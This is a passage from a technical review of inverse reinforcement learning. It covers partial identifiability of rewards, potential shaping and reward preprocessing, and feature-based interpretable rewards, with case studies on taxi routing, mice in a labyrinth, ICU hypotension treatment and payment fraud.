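Mindermann and Armstrong propose adding assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call them "normative" because no amount of observation can supply them. They point out that people often agree when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes. People must therefore share such assumptions, and a method for inferring rewards could in principle use them too.

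All the methods in the first section assume a planner, either optimal or noisy, and a wrong assumption gives a wrong reward. Steinhardt and Evans illustrated this in a simulation from the late 2010s. Alice has nine days to write a paper, writing is tedious, and she puts it off until the last possible day. After six days of waiting, a model that treats her as rational apart from random noise assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper, because a rational person would write it on the first day or not at all. Given the same behaviour, a model that allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which something unpleasant counts for much more when it is close, never assigns a high probability to that.

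A model can make this kind of mistake and still predict behaviour accurately. In another of their examples, someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model with the right goal but a slight error in how the task leads to it could easily do worse.

Theorists have since worked out how much of the reward could be inferred with some of the better planners. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) covers agents like Alice. If such an agent foresees its own changes of mind and chooses with some noise, its behaviour determines the reward up to a modified form of potential shaping. With the right model of Alice, her reward would therefore remain ambiguous in much the same way as in the corridor.

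Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, studied agents that are still learning what is rewarding, such as a viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. If we assume only that the agent's average loss, compared with the best policy, eventually shrinks to zero, an observer can predict good actions by assigning all the reward to whatever the agent last did in each state. That reward only restates the policy, and no method is guaranteed to recover the true one. If the agent chooses by the noisy formula and its estimates converge on the truth, an observer can infer how much the actions are worth from how often the agent takes each one, up to a convention about the total.

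We shouldn't expect to find an exactly correct planner. In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Skalse notes that a complete model of how people's behaviour relates to their preferences would amount to a recipe for building general artificial intelligence. So it matters whether a small error in the model leads to a small error in the reward. If it doesn't, Skalse thinks we should probably give up on IRL.

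### Watching the agent somewhere else

Once we assume a planner, more evidence can narrow the set of possible rewards. Cao and colleagues proved that observing two agents with the same reward is enough to determine it up to an added constant, provided that their environments or discount factors differ in the right way. Both must be maximum-entropy agents, and the observer must know their action probabilities. Each agent has its own unknown V, but the formula must give the same reward for both. This gives one equation for every state and action, which is usually enough to determine both sets of values.

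Whether the observations determine the reward depends on the environments. In the corridor, observing a second agent with a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9 determines the reward up to a constant. Observing the agent with and without the wall between A and B helps much less, because it ties together the free numbers at A and B but leaves the other three free. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains such failures in terms of shaping. If a potential in one environment and a potential in the other change the reward in the same way, someone observing both environments can't distinguish the changed reward from the original. When two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated probabilities can also cause large errors in the reward.

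A deadline can serve the same purpose as a second environment. As time runs out, the agent's behaviour changes while its reward stays the same. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which the changing behaviour determines the reward up to a constant. The corridor satisfies these conditions. For an agent that starts at A, a deadline of five steps is enough if the observer knows the action probabilities at each step and what the agent receives at the end.

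Restricting the reward in advance also helps to identify it. If the reward depends only on the state, the odds of moving right rather than left at each state determine the differences in V, and in the corridor this determines the reward up to a constant. Rawat and Rust describe how Fu and colleagues (2018) built this restriction into a learning algorithm, with one neural network for the reward and another for the potential. Fu and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated four-legged robot by disabling two of its legs. The robot learned to crawl, while one trained with an earlier method, whose learned reward still reflected the dynamics of the intact robot, failed completely.

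Economists often assume instead that they know the reward of one action in each state. In their study of serialised stories, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this for rewards that depend on actions, setting the reward for giving up on a story to zero and measuring everything else against it. Rawat and Rust warn that this kind of assumption is "far from innocuous", because a wrong one still fits the behaviour perfectly. In the corridor, the formula gives positive rewards for going right if we assume that going left always has a reward of 0, but negative rewards for going left if we assume that going right always has a reward of 0.

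None of this answers Mindermann and Armstrong if the planner is still unknown. A planner that ignores the reward fits the agent's behaviour however many environments we observe.

### Reporting the whole set

The remaining option is to report every reward that fits the behaviour. For an optimal agent, these rewards form a "feasible reward set", which Ng and Russell's linear inequalities already described. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several imperfect demonstrators. The user states an upper limit on how far each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of optimal. Each limit becomes a linear constraint, and the set contains every reward that satisfies all the constraints.

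Adding a demonstrator can shrink the set of rewards but never enlarge it. The set is certain to shrink if the new demonstrator tries enough actions that nobody had tried before and its stated limit is tight enough. With sufficiently varied demonstrators, the method can even recover rewards under which the best policy is optimal, although nobody demonstrated that policy. These results depend on the stated limits being correct, so the user now supplies the assumption about rationality as a number. A constant reward, which makes every policy optimal, satisfies every constraint, so Kim and colleagues need further criteria to pick a useful reward from the set.

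A set of rewards is even harder to read than one table, but some statements are true of every reward in it. For a maximum-entropy agent in the corridor, shaping cannot change how two trips with the same start, end and duration compare. In the shaped table, going from B to C and back earns 3.7 + 0.9 × (−3.9) = 0.19, and going from B to A and back earns 4.6 + 0.9 × (−4.9) = 0.19. Both trips earn 0 under the original reward. A summary could safely include such comparisons, though we could also compute them from the policy alone by using log π as the reward.

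Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026) showing that some predictions about changed circumstances are the same for every reward that fits. Suppose the owner of the corridor charges a toll for going left at C but leaves the layout alone. If we know the size of the toll in units of the reward, we can subtract it from any fitting reward and predict the same new behaviour, because the fitting rewards still differ only by shaping. If the owner builds a wall instead, the fitting rewards give different predictions, and the observer has to decide which reward to trust.

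## Choosing the most readable of the equivalent rewards

When many rewards fit the same behaviour, an observer can choose the one that is easiest to read. Jenner and Gleave turned this idea into a procedure that they call reward preprocessing, because it comes before anyone plots the reward. It starts from a reward that some algorithm has already learned. The user decides which other rewards count as equivalent to it, defines a cost that measures how hard a reward is to read, and searches for the equivalent with the lowest cost. In symbols,

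r′ = arg min J(r̂), over all r̂ ~ r,

where r is the learned reward, r̂ ~ r means that r̂ is equivalent to it, and J is the cost.

Jenner and Gleave count two rewards as equivalent if they differ by potential shaping, so they search for the potential Φ that gives r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) the lowest penalty for being hard to read. In a small grid, Φ is a list with one number per state, and in larger environments a neural network computes it. Gradient descent adjusts Φ to lower the penalty. This requires no planning, and the learned reward can have any form, as long as a computer can evaluate it on a given transition.

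They tried two cost functions. The sparsity cost is the average of |r| over transitions. When it is low, a reader can ignore most entries. Counting the non-zero entries would be more direct, but the count changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't minimise it, and noise makes almost every entry of a learned reward slightly different from zero. The smoothness cost is the average absolute change in reward from one step to the next. When it is low, a reader can follow the reward's trend over time instead of studying each number. Each cost also has a version that replaces the absolute value |x| with log(1 + |x|), which penalises a few large values less heavily.

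Neither cost captures readability in general. A reward with one value in the north of a map and another in the south is easy to understand but not sparse. Jenner and Gleave therefore suggest using several costs and letting the user choose among the resulting rewards. Shehab and colleagues prefer rewards that rarely change, and this preference could serve as another cost.

### Gridworlds and a mountain car

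Jenner and Gleave's 2022 experiments began with a 10 × 10 grid and a reward of 1 at the top right square. They disguised this reward by shaping it with the distance to the goal, with the negative of that distance, and with random numbers. Each time, preprocessing recovered a reward close to the original. It also worked for a reward that favoured a particular diagonal path to the goal. That reward isn't sparse, but it still scored lower than its disguised versions on the measure that preprocessing minimises.

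Rewards learned from data were harder to make readable. Jenner and Gleave trained one set on simulated comparisons between trajectories and another on simulated expert demonstrations, using Fu and colleagues' algorithm from the previous section. After preprocessing, the goal square tended to stand out more in the rewards learned from comparisons, but the plots were still very noisy. The rewards learned from demonstrations were even further from the true reward.

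They infer that the remaining noise comes from errors in the learned reward. If a learned reward differed from the true one only by shaping, preprocessing should have removed the difference, as it did for the hand-made rewards. Shaping also can't cancel independent errors in the rewards for every transition, because the grid has 460 possible transitions, counting staying put, but only 100 potentials. These errors may still do no harm in the grid itself, just as the penalty of 100 for going left at A did none in the corridor.

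The two methods probably make errors for different reasons. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons between fragments of trajectories determine the reward of every possible transition exactly, if the level of noise in the judgements is known. The noise in the rewards learned from comparisons must therefore come from limited data or imperfect fitting. By contrast, even unlimited demonstrations by an optimal agent leave the reward almost unconstrained in states the agent never visits. This may be why the rewards learned from demonstrations did worse.

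The second environment was mountain car, a standard test problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. It has infinitely many states, so Jenner and Gleave plotted the reward over time during five expert runs. They learned one reward from comparisons based on the true reward, and another from comparisons based on the true reward shaped with the optimal value function. The second was meant to imitate people, who tend to give credit for progress. Preprocessing made both curves simpler, especially the second, but some noise remained. When they preprocessed shaped versions of the true reward directly, the curves were simple and had no noise, so they conclude that the remaining noise probably reflects the learned rewards' errors accurately.

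This inference is weaker for mountain car than for the grid. Φ was a small neural network, and the check with the true reward shows only that it can undo smooth shaping, so it might not be able to undo jagged shaping. Φ can also make a complicated reward look simple. Along a single path that never revisits a state, we can set Φ at each point to the discounted reward still to come. The shaped reward is then zero at every step, whatever the original reward was, so a clean curve along a few paths does not prove that the reward is simple.

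### Two readings of the corridor

In the corridor, the choice of cost function changes what a reader would conclude about the agent. If we count non-zero entries, we choose the original reward, because its only non-zero entry is the 1 for entering E and no equivalent reward has fewer.

Its absolute values also sum to 1, but here another reward does better. Let Φ be the value function, so A to D have potentials of 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. E keeps a potential of 0, as Jenner and Gleave require for states that end an episode. Going right at C then gives 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, and going left gives 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171.

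| State | Shaped reward for left | Shaped reward for right |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.073 | 0 |
| B | −0.154 | 0 |
| C | −0.171 | 0 |
| D | −0.19 | 0 |

These absolute values sum to 0.588, the lowest total any potential can achieve. The original reward is for reaching E, while this one penalises turning back. Each penalty equals the value the agent loses through delay. Turning back delays the agent by two steps, so it loses 1 − 0.9² = 19% of its current state's value. Going left at A wastes only one step, so it loses 10%.

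The smoothness cost selects a third reward. If A to D all have a potential of 1.11 and E has 0, every move gives −0.111, including the move into E. This reads "every step costs the same until you get out". Each of the three rewards wins under one cost:

| Reading | Non-zero entries | Sum of absolute values | Sum of changes between successive moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach E | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Do not turn back | 4 | 0.588 | 1.22 |
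| Every step costs the same | 8 | 0.889 | 0 |

The size of the environment matters too. A longer corridor has more left moves to penalise, so with nine or more states "reach E" also has the lowest sum of absolute values. Something similar presumably happened in Jenner and Gleave's grid, where minimising this sum did recover the goal.

All three rewards lead to the same behaviour in any environment, but their short readings do not all predict it. Suppose someone opens a door from B straight to E. With Φ = V, the shaped reward for going through it is 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.81 = 0.19, so an agent that plans with this reward will use the door. A person who has read "reach E" would expect this, but a person who has only read "do not turn back" has no reason to.

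"Do not turn back" is more useful for predicting what the agent does in the corridor as it stands. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) explain in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that shaping with the optimal value function turns the reward into the optimal advantage function, which measures how much worse each action is than the best one. An agent can then act optimally by taking whichever action has the highest immediate reward, so a reader can predict its behaviour without planning ahead. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) uses the same fact to define a measure in which a reward is potentially sparse if some shaping would improve the behaviour of an agent that looks only one step ahead.

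Some learned rewards may already be in this form. Knox and colleagues argue that when people compare two pieces of behaviour, they judge how far each falls short of the best possible behaviour rather than how much reward it collects. If they are right, an algorithm that assumes people add up rewards will learn an approximation of the advantage function instead of the reward. Anyone looking for the goal in that function would have to remove the shaping first, and in a small environment, minimising the sum of absolute values may put the shaping back.

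### Which rewards to count as equivalent

Shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment, so a preprocessed reward is still equivalent to the original after someone moves a wall. An observer who cares about only one environment can allow more changes to the reward, and so may find a simpler one. For example, they can move reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same.

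For example, suppose the floor at D is slippery, so that going right succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent at D. A reward of 1 for entering E averages 0.9 per attempt, and so does a reward of 9 for slipping and 0 for entering E. Every policy therefore earns the same total on average under both. But once the floor is dry, the agent earns nothing for any move under the second reward, so it has no reason to go to E. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, a redistributed reward can have any average value.

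*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number are the only changes that preserve the ranking of all policies in a fixed environment. If we only want to preserve the best policy, we can make other changes too. In the corridor, we could round "do not turn back" to −1 for every left move and 0 for every right move, which is easier to remember than the four decimals.

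Rounding loses information about which mistakes are worse. For an agent that starts at A, wasting one step there and then going right is worth 0.656 under the original reward, while walking to D, turning back once and then going right is worth 0.590. Under the rounded reward, the first plan is worth −1 and the second −0.729, so the second is now better. The rounded reward still predicts what a perfect agent does, but it is misleading about an agent that sometimes makes mistakes.

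Jenner and Gleave hoped that partial knowledge of the environment would allow more changes than shaping without tying the result to a single set of dynamics. A follow-up paper, *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022), makes this look less likely. It considers an observer who knows, for example, that the environment is a grid, but not where the walls are. It proves that shaping is still the only term one can add to any reward without changing the optimal policies, provided that the agent may be able to choose between any two neighbouring states it could move to. A different term, tailored to one reward, may still leave that reward's optimal policies unchanged.

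For some purposes, rewards that are equivalent under shaping are not interchangeable, because a learning algorithm may find the best policy with one and miss it with another. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) trained an agent on a 25 × 25 grid with the optimal value function as the potential. This should make learning easy, since every best move gives a reward of 0 and every other move gives less. When the agent's initial estimates of the action values were all 1 or all −1, it had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 training steps. With initial estimates of 0, it learned quickly, though its performance took much longer to stabilise.

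Wiewiora had earlier shown that shaping has the same effect on such a learner as adding the potential to its initial estimates. A readable equivalent reward can therefore mislead readers about an agent still in training, unless they also know its initial estimates. This matters less for experienced taxi drivers, who have already learned their routes.

Rewards that are easy to read can be hard to learn from. The thesis *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) treats sparseness as a proxy for interpretability and balances it against how much the reward guides the learner. "Reach E" is the sparsest reward for the corridor, but an agent at A gets no feedback until it has taken four steps in the right direction. "Do not turn back" gives feedback on every wrong move.

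### Choosing a representative for other reasons

Much of the other work on choosing among equivalent rewards has goals other than readability, such as comparing two learned rewards. To remove differences that are only shaping, researchers first apply a canonicalisation, a rule that turns all equivalent rewards into the same representative. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues give a simple one that uses the value function of any chosen reference policy as the potential. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) proposes another for cases where only a few transitions have been sampled.

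In the corridor, the rule of Skalse, Motwani and colleagues turns "reach E" into "do not turn back" if the reference policy is "always go right". If the reference policy is "always go left", the agent never reaches E, so all the values are zero and the rule leaves "reach E" unchanged. A canonical reward is therefore unique only once someone has chosen a reference policy, and that choice can determine whether the reward refers to a goal.

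Economists' conventions have the same effect. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes several of them as ways of fixing the average reward in each state under a reference policy, and *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves that only one of the equivalent rewards then remains. Both papers use that reward for estimation, and the first also uses it for transfer to a new environment. In the corridor, setting the reward for left moves to 0, as in the previous section, gives a reward that reads as "reach E", while setting the reward for right moves to 0 gives one that reads as "do not turn back".

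Jenner and colleagues avoid the reference policy by picking the reward with the smallest sum of squares. They prove that each class of rewards related by shaping has exactly one such reward. For the corridor, with the potential of E still at 0, it has eight non-zero entries. Entering E gives 0.063, and every other move gives between −0.12 and −0.064. This reward is harder to read than any of the three above, because squaring penalises large numbers so heavily that the rule spreads the single 1 over the whole corridor.

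Two surveys from 2025 still present Jenner and Gleave's procedure as a way to make rewards readable. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists it alongside other work on sparse and smooth rewards. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends it for evaluating learned rewards, on the grounds that characteristics of the shaped reward may also apply to the original. This is true only of characteristics that shaping does not change, such as which of two policies is better, and not of whether a reward is sparse or punishes turning back.

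*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) objects that interpretable forms of a reward can make a method perform worse. The objection is reasonable for rewards that are trained in a simple form, but it doesn't apply to preprocessing used only for display, since the agent can keep using the original reward.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, choose a reward according to its intended use. The user specifies a loss, such as how badly an agent would do in a new environment, and the method minimises the worst-case loss over all the rewards that fit the behaviour. When the output is a single reward, the best choice may not fit the behaviour itself, because a compromise between the candidates can have a lower worst-case loss than any of them. For a summary, a natural loss would be how often its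 reader mispredicts the agent. Sparsity and smoothness are stand-ins for that loss, and in the corridor they lead to different summaries.

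## Finding terms in which the reward can be stated

A sparse or smooth reward is still a list of numbers attached to transitions, and someone has to put it into words. A common alternative is to choose the words first. The analyst lists measurable properties of states or transitions, called features, and considers only rewards that are weighted sums of them:

r = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₖφₖ.

If φ₁ is the length of a road in kilometres, for example, w₁ is the reward per kilometre. Without discounting, a route's total reward is the same weighted sum applied to its total kilometres, minutes and turns. A reader can then compare two routes with a few multiplications, without looking up the reward for each road segment.

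A linear reward is readable only if it has few features and the reader understands them. The linear form alone does not ensure this, because we can write any reward table as a linear reward by giving each entry its own feature, equal to 1 for that transition and 0 for every other. The Google Maps model with one number per edge works this way.

The list of features also limits what the algorithm can find. In the corridor, the algorithm infers "reach E" if the only feature listed is "entered E", but "do not turn back" if the only feature is "moved left". *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) describes an interpretable account of behaviour as a projection onto a space of parameters that people choose. A projection always gives an answer, even if that space cannot represent the agent's real reason.

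### Twenty-two properties of a road

In the 2008 Pittsburgh taxi study, people did most of the summarising before the algorithm ran. Ziebart and colleagues classified each of the more than 300,000 road segments by road type, speed and number of lanes, and each move between segments as straight, left, right, hard left or hard right. They then counted the miles in each class and the moves of each kind, which gave 22 features. The algorithm also received the destination of every trip, so the weights describe how drivers prefer to travel, not where they wanted to go.

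Fitting so few weights took little data. Ziebart and colleagues used about 1,850 trips to find the weights and 7,403 others to test them. On 53% of the test trips, the predicted route matched at least 90% of the distance driven, compared with 43% for a model that always predicted the fastest route. The 22 terms therefore capture part of how these drivers chose their routes, but miss a good deal.

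The 22 features record no traffic, stops, weather or time of day, which seem to affect the routes drivers prefer. In a companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) describe the weights as the reasons for preferring one behaviour to another. They also surveyed 21 students who drove regularly in the city. Eighteen disliked being stuck behind a slow driver, and 14 liked longer routes with no stops. On one familiar trip, only six chose the same route in all six situations they were asked about, which included rush hour, midnight and just after snow.

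Leaving out a feature can also distort the weights of the others. Suppose drivers get stuck behind slow vehicles mostly on single-lane roads. If slow vehicles aren't among the features, the algorithm will give single-lane roads a worse weight, and a reader will conclude that drivers dislike narrow roads. The predictions may be accurate for years, until the slow vehicles leave those roads and drivers start using them.

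### How weights mislead

Even when the features include everything relevant, the learned weights can misrepresent what someone cares about. Suppose traffic in a town moves at 1 km a minute on every road, and the features are distance in kilometres and time in minutes. An 8 km trip takes 8 minutes, so the weights (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (−0.5, −0.5) all give it a total of −8. They also agree on every other route, so no number of recorded trips can show whether a driver minds the distance, the time or both. Weights of (4, −5) fit equally well, even though they imply that the driver likes longer distances.

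The difference matters once the town opens a ring road where traffic moves at 2 km a minute. Drivers can then make the same trip by the old route or by a longer but faster one.

| Weights on distance and time | Old route: 8 km, 8 minutes | Ring road: 12 km, 6 minutes | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | −8 | −12 | Old route |
| (0, −1) | −8 | −6 | Ring road |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | −8 | −9 | Old route |

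The weights the algorithm reports depend on its penalty. A penalty on absolute values is the same for all three rows, while a penalty on squares is lowest for (−0.5, −0.5), whose squares sum to 0.5 instead of 1. A reader who doesn't know this would mistake the equal weights for a finding about the driver.

The Pittsburgh features have the same problem. Each segment belongs to one road type, one speed class and one lane class, so the miles summed over all road types equal the length of the route, as do the miles summed over speed classes or lane classes. If we raise the penalty for every road type by one second per mile and lower the penalty for every speed class by the same amount, the total for every route stays the same. A reader can compare the total penalty for a mile on two kinds of road, but the way that penalty is split among type, speed and lanes is partly a convention.

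The size of a weight also depends on the units. If we measure time in seconds, a weight of −0.5 per minute becomes −0.0083 per second, and distance appears to matter sixty times as much relative to time. Ziebart and colleagues avoided this by converting their weights into seconds of driving. Their model adds a penalty of 1.4 seconds for each road segment, whatever its length, which discourages routes made up of many short roads. Even in common units, a feature with a large weight has no influence if it is the same for every option. To judge how much a feature matters, a reader needs to know both its weight and how much the feature varies between options.

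In a maximum-entropy model, the overall scale of the weights also reflects how consistently the driver chooses. Doubling every weight leaves the best route unchanged but makes the driver more likely to take it. A driver with larger weights than another may therefore be more consistent without caring more about anything in particular.

### Building and selecting features automatically

Simple features often need to be combined before a weighted sum can express what an agent wants. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) uses a simulated highway where one expert driver, the "outlaw", speeds but slows down near police cars. Suppose the reward has a weight a on "driving fast" and a weight b on "police nearby". Speeding up then changes the reward by a whether or not the police are there, so no choice of a and b produces the outlaw's behaviour.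 If we add a feature for "driving fast and police nearby" with weight c, speeding up near the police changes the reward by a + c, which can be negative even though a is positive.

Their algorithm builds such conjunctions from a large collection of simple component features, keeping those relevant to the demonstrations. On a new stretch of highway, its policy mispredicted 24.2% of the outlaw's behaviour, compared with 27.2% for a method that gave each component its own weight. This is a small difference, but the policy with conjunctions matched the outlaw's average speed of 2.38, while the other method's policy averaged 1.06.

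Levine and colleagues also tested a method that builds combined features but has no good way to discard irrelevant ones. When they started it from a single feature they knew to be relevant, the resulting policy mispredicted 24.1% of the lawful driver's behaviour and matched the driver's average speed exactly. But it sometimes sped in the right lane, the one thing the lawful driver avoids. Overall accuracy is evidently a poor test of whether a reward contains the rule that a summary most needs to state.

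People still have to supply the components. *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) proposed a statistical method for finding useful conjunctions, but it also starts from features that someone has defined in advance. The components also determine where the reward applies. According to the abstract of *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a reward carries over to any new environment in which its components are well defined. For example, half of the outlaw's rule has no meaning on a highway with no police cars.

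*Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, 2024) generates candidate reward features automatically from a robot's state variables, such as joint angles and speeds. The candidates are the variables themselves, their pairwise products, and third-order terms. In the maximum-entropy model, paths with higher rewards are more probable, so if a feature belongs in the reward, its total along a path should correlate with the path's probability. The method estimates these probabilities from the expert's recordings, adds some runs by a poorly trained agent as examples of improbable behaviour, and ranks the candidates by correlation. It keeps the best candidates and then fits their weights with maximum-entropy IRL.

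They tested the method on four simulated robots. The final rewards had between 10 and 20 weights, while the neural networks they used for comparison had 609. On a two-legged walker, an agent trained with the features the algorithm selected scored 3,108, compared with 1,233 for the best hand-picked features and 4,242 for the expert.

Baimukashev and colleagues call these rewards transparent because they are compact and a person can edit them, but such rewards can still be hard to understand. A person can read a weight on the product of a knee angle and a hip speed, but few could say what it means for walking. Because the method ranks candidates one at a time, it would also give distance and time the same rank in the town with one speed, so the ranking would not show which of them matters. The state variables already have names, but for features taken from a language model's internal activations,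 someone has to work out the names as well.

### Mice in a labyrinth

When researchers apply IRL to animals or people, they have no true reward to compare the learned reward with. They can test whether the learned reward predicts behaviour left out of the fitting. But if they give it a name such as "explore", they are also making a claim about the subject's goal, and they need to test that claim separately.

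*Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) uses recordings that Rosenberg and colleagues made of mice in a dark labyrinth with 127 locations. Two groups of ten mice could each move freely for seven hours. One group was thirsty and could drink at a port at the end of one branch. The other had enough water beforehand and had no port in its labyrinth.

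They modelled the reward at location s and time t as

r_t(s) = α₁(t)u₁(s) + α₂(t)u₂(s) + …

Each u is a "goal map", a feature that the algorithm learns from the data and that gives every location a number. Each α is a weight that drifts slowly over time. With 127 locations, two maps and 20 time steps, the model needs 2 × (127 + 20) = 294 numbers, while a separate reward for every location at every step would need 2,540.

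For the thirsty mice, Ashwood and colleagues grouped similar trips and selected 200, of which they used 160 for fitting. Two maps were enough to predict the other 40 trips well, and a third repeated one of the first two. One map had a high value at the water port and the other at the entrance to the mice's home. The weight on the water map started high and fell, and after about six seconds home became the more rewarding place. The other group of mice also had a home map, along with a second map that was low at home, fairly high at many other locations and very high at one location close to home, which Ashwood and colleagues named the "explore" map.

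For both groups, the model predicted the held-out trips far better than two methods that assumed a fixed reward. The name "water" has further support because the experimenters controlled the mice's thirst and the port. In the group without water, the reward at the port's usual location was about average. The name "explore" lacks such support, since adding a constant to every location's reward doesn't change behaviour, and a map that is low at home and higher elsewhere could equally mean "get away from home". The location close to home may stand out only because the mice pass it on their way in.

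The weights may also appear to change because the states don't record whether the mouse has just drunk. Ashwood and colleagues attribute the growing pull of home to satiation and fatigue, but their data contain about 4,000 one-second decisions, or only about 20 seconds per trip, so the mice would have had to tire very quickly. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026), a reanalysis of the thirsty mice, notes that the port gives water at most once every 90 seconds. A mouse that has just drunk therefore has nothing to gain by staying, even if it is as thirsty and energetic as before. If the states included whether it had just drunk, a single unchanging reward might explain the whole trip.

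The reanalysis models a mouse that switches between intentions depending on what it has done so far. It predicted held-out behaviour better than an earlier switching model, with a log-likelihood of −0.65 against −0.73 (higher is better). It identifies three intentions in the thirsty mice, labelled water, home and explore, whereas Ashwood and colleagues needed only two maps for their selected trips. The two studies also use "explore" differently. In the reanalysis, exploring mice spread their actions over the outer parts of the labyrinth with no main target, whereas Ashwood and colleagues' explore map had a very strong target next to home.

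Brain recordings can test an inferred reward against something other than behaviour. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) inferred rewards for mice moving around an arena with no explicit rewards, treating recurring actions such as grooming and sniffing as the states. The average inferred rewards had a correlation of about 0.3 with measured dopamine, a brain chemical that carries signals about reward. This correlation is some evidence that the inferred rewards correspond to something in the animal, but it accounts for only about 9% of the variation and can't show which words describe the reward best.

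### Low blood pressure in intensive care

Unlike mice, doctors can say whether a list of goals sounds right. *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management* (Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, 2020) studies how doctors in a Boston hospital treated low blood pressure between 2001 and 2012. The data cover 16,502 patients in 30-minute steps. The paper groups the treatment at each step into one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

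The researchers interviewed intensive-care doctors and found that the doctors tend to think in ranges, such as acceptable or worrying blood pressure. They then consulted clinicians to choose five measurements, which were blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, creatinine (a marker of kidney function) and lactate (which tends to rise when tissues lack oxygen). The algorithm chose the cut-offs that divided each measurement into low, medium and high, and learned a reward for each of the 3⁵ = 243 combinations. These combinations are conjunctions, like those in Levine's highway example. A penalty on the rewards' absolute values left about 73 combinations with a reward clearly different from zero.

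The policy this reward produced chose the same treatment as the doctors in 64% of held-out steps, compared with 71% for a neural-network reward and 74% for a model that copied the doctors directly. Most of its mistakes were close to the doctors' choice, but it did worst at high doses, where the five measurements may not capture what the doctors were reacting to.

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez showed the learned ranges and rewards to one practising intensive-care doctor. The best and worst combinations matched the doctor's intuition that low blood pressure and low urine output are bad and higher values are good. The cut-off for low blood pressure, about 47, was lower than the doctor expected, but he reasoned that one might act at 55 to avoid 47. Some intermediate rewards made less sense. In places, the reward penalised creatinine more than blood pressure, although these treatments can do little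 about creatinine. The intermediate rewards also changed order when the researchers ran the algorithm again, while the extreme ones stayed much the same.

The review was useful because it separated the parts of the reward that looked right from those that might be accidents of fitting. But it was a weak test of the doctors' goals, because the reviewer already knew what the treatment was for and could find a reason for a surprising number like 47. A stricter test would have mixed the learned reward with plausible false ones, or asked the doctor to use it to predict treatments.

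The review also could not reveal a goal that the features could not express. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez give the example of a doctor who might say that vasopressors are meant to raise blood pressure, but forget to mention keeping the dose low to avoid harming the patient. They hoped IRL would expose unstated goals like this, but their readable reward depends only on the five measurements of the patient's condition, so it has no term for the dose. They acknowledge that doctors also act on factors missing from the data, and that the records mix the decisions of many people.

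### Payment fraud

Fraudsters can't review a list of their goals, so analysts have to test the list another way. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from November 2026, uses records from the payment company Ant International covering about 1.29 million users and 26.28 million payments. The demonstrations are sequences that end in a fraudulent payment. The state is the history of payments and their outcomes, and an action is the next payment, with its card, device, amount and waiting time.

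The reward is a weighted sum of features that the researchers fixed in advance. Some features combine an action with the outcome before it, such as one that equals 1 when someone switches cards but keeps the same device straight after a rejection. During training, the algorithm compares real fraud with sequences from its current policy and raises the weight of any feature that is more common in the real fraud. A high weight therefore means that fraudsters do something more often than the policy did at that stage of training. It doesn't mean that they do it more often than honest customers, who may also try another card when a payment fails.

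To interpret a real sequence of payments, the researchers compare the reward of each payment with the average reward of a set of alternatives the person could have chosen. In one fraudulent sequence, this comparison picked out a run of rapid attempts with several cards at one fixed amount, followed by more attempts at a lower one. The features that contributed most included repeating an amount and switching cards after a failure. The researchers turned the pattern into a rule, which matched 35 of 885 fraudulent sequences (3.95%) and 4 of 1,604 legitimate ones (0.25%). They had fixed the rule before counting the matches, and the gap remained when they changed how far the amount had to drop.

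The pattern is associated with fraud, although it appears in fewer than one in 25 fraudulent sequences. The rule uses only the payment records, so the counts would be the same if an analyst had spotted the pattern by eye. The counts show that the reward led the researchers to a useful pattern, but they don't establish whether the reward's weights describe what fraudsters want.

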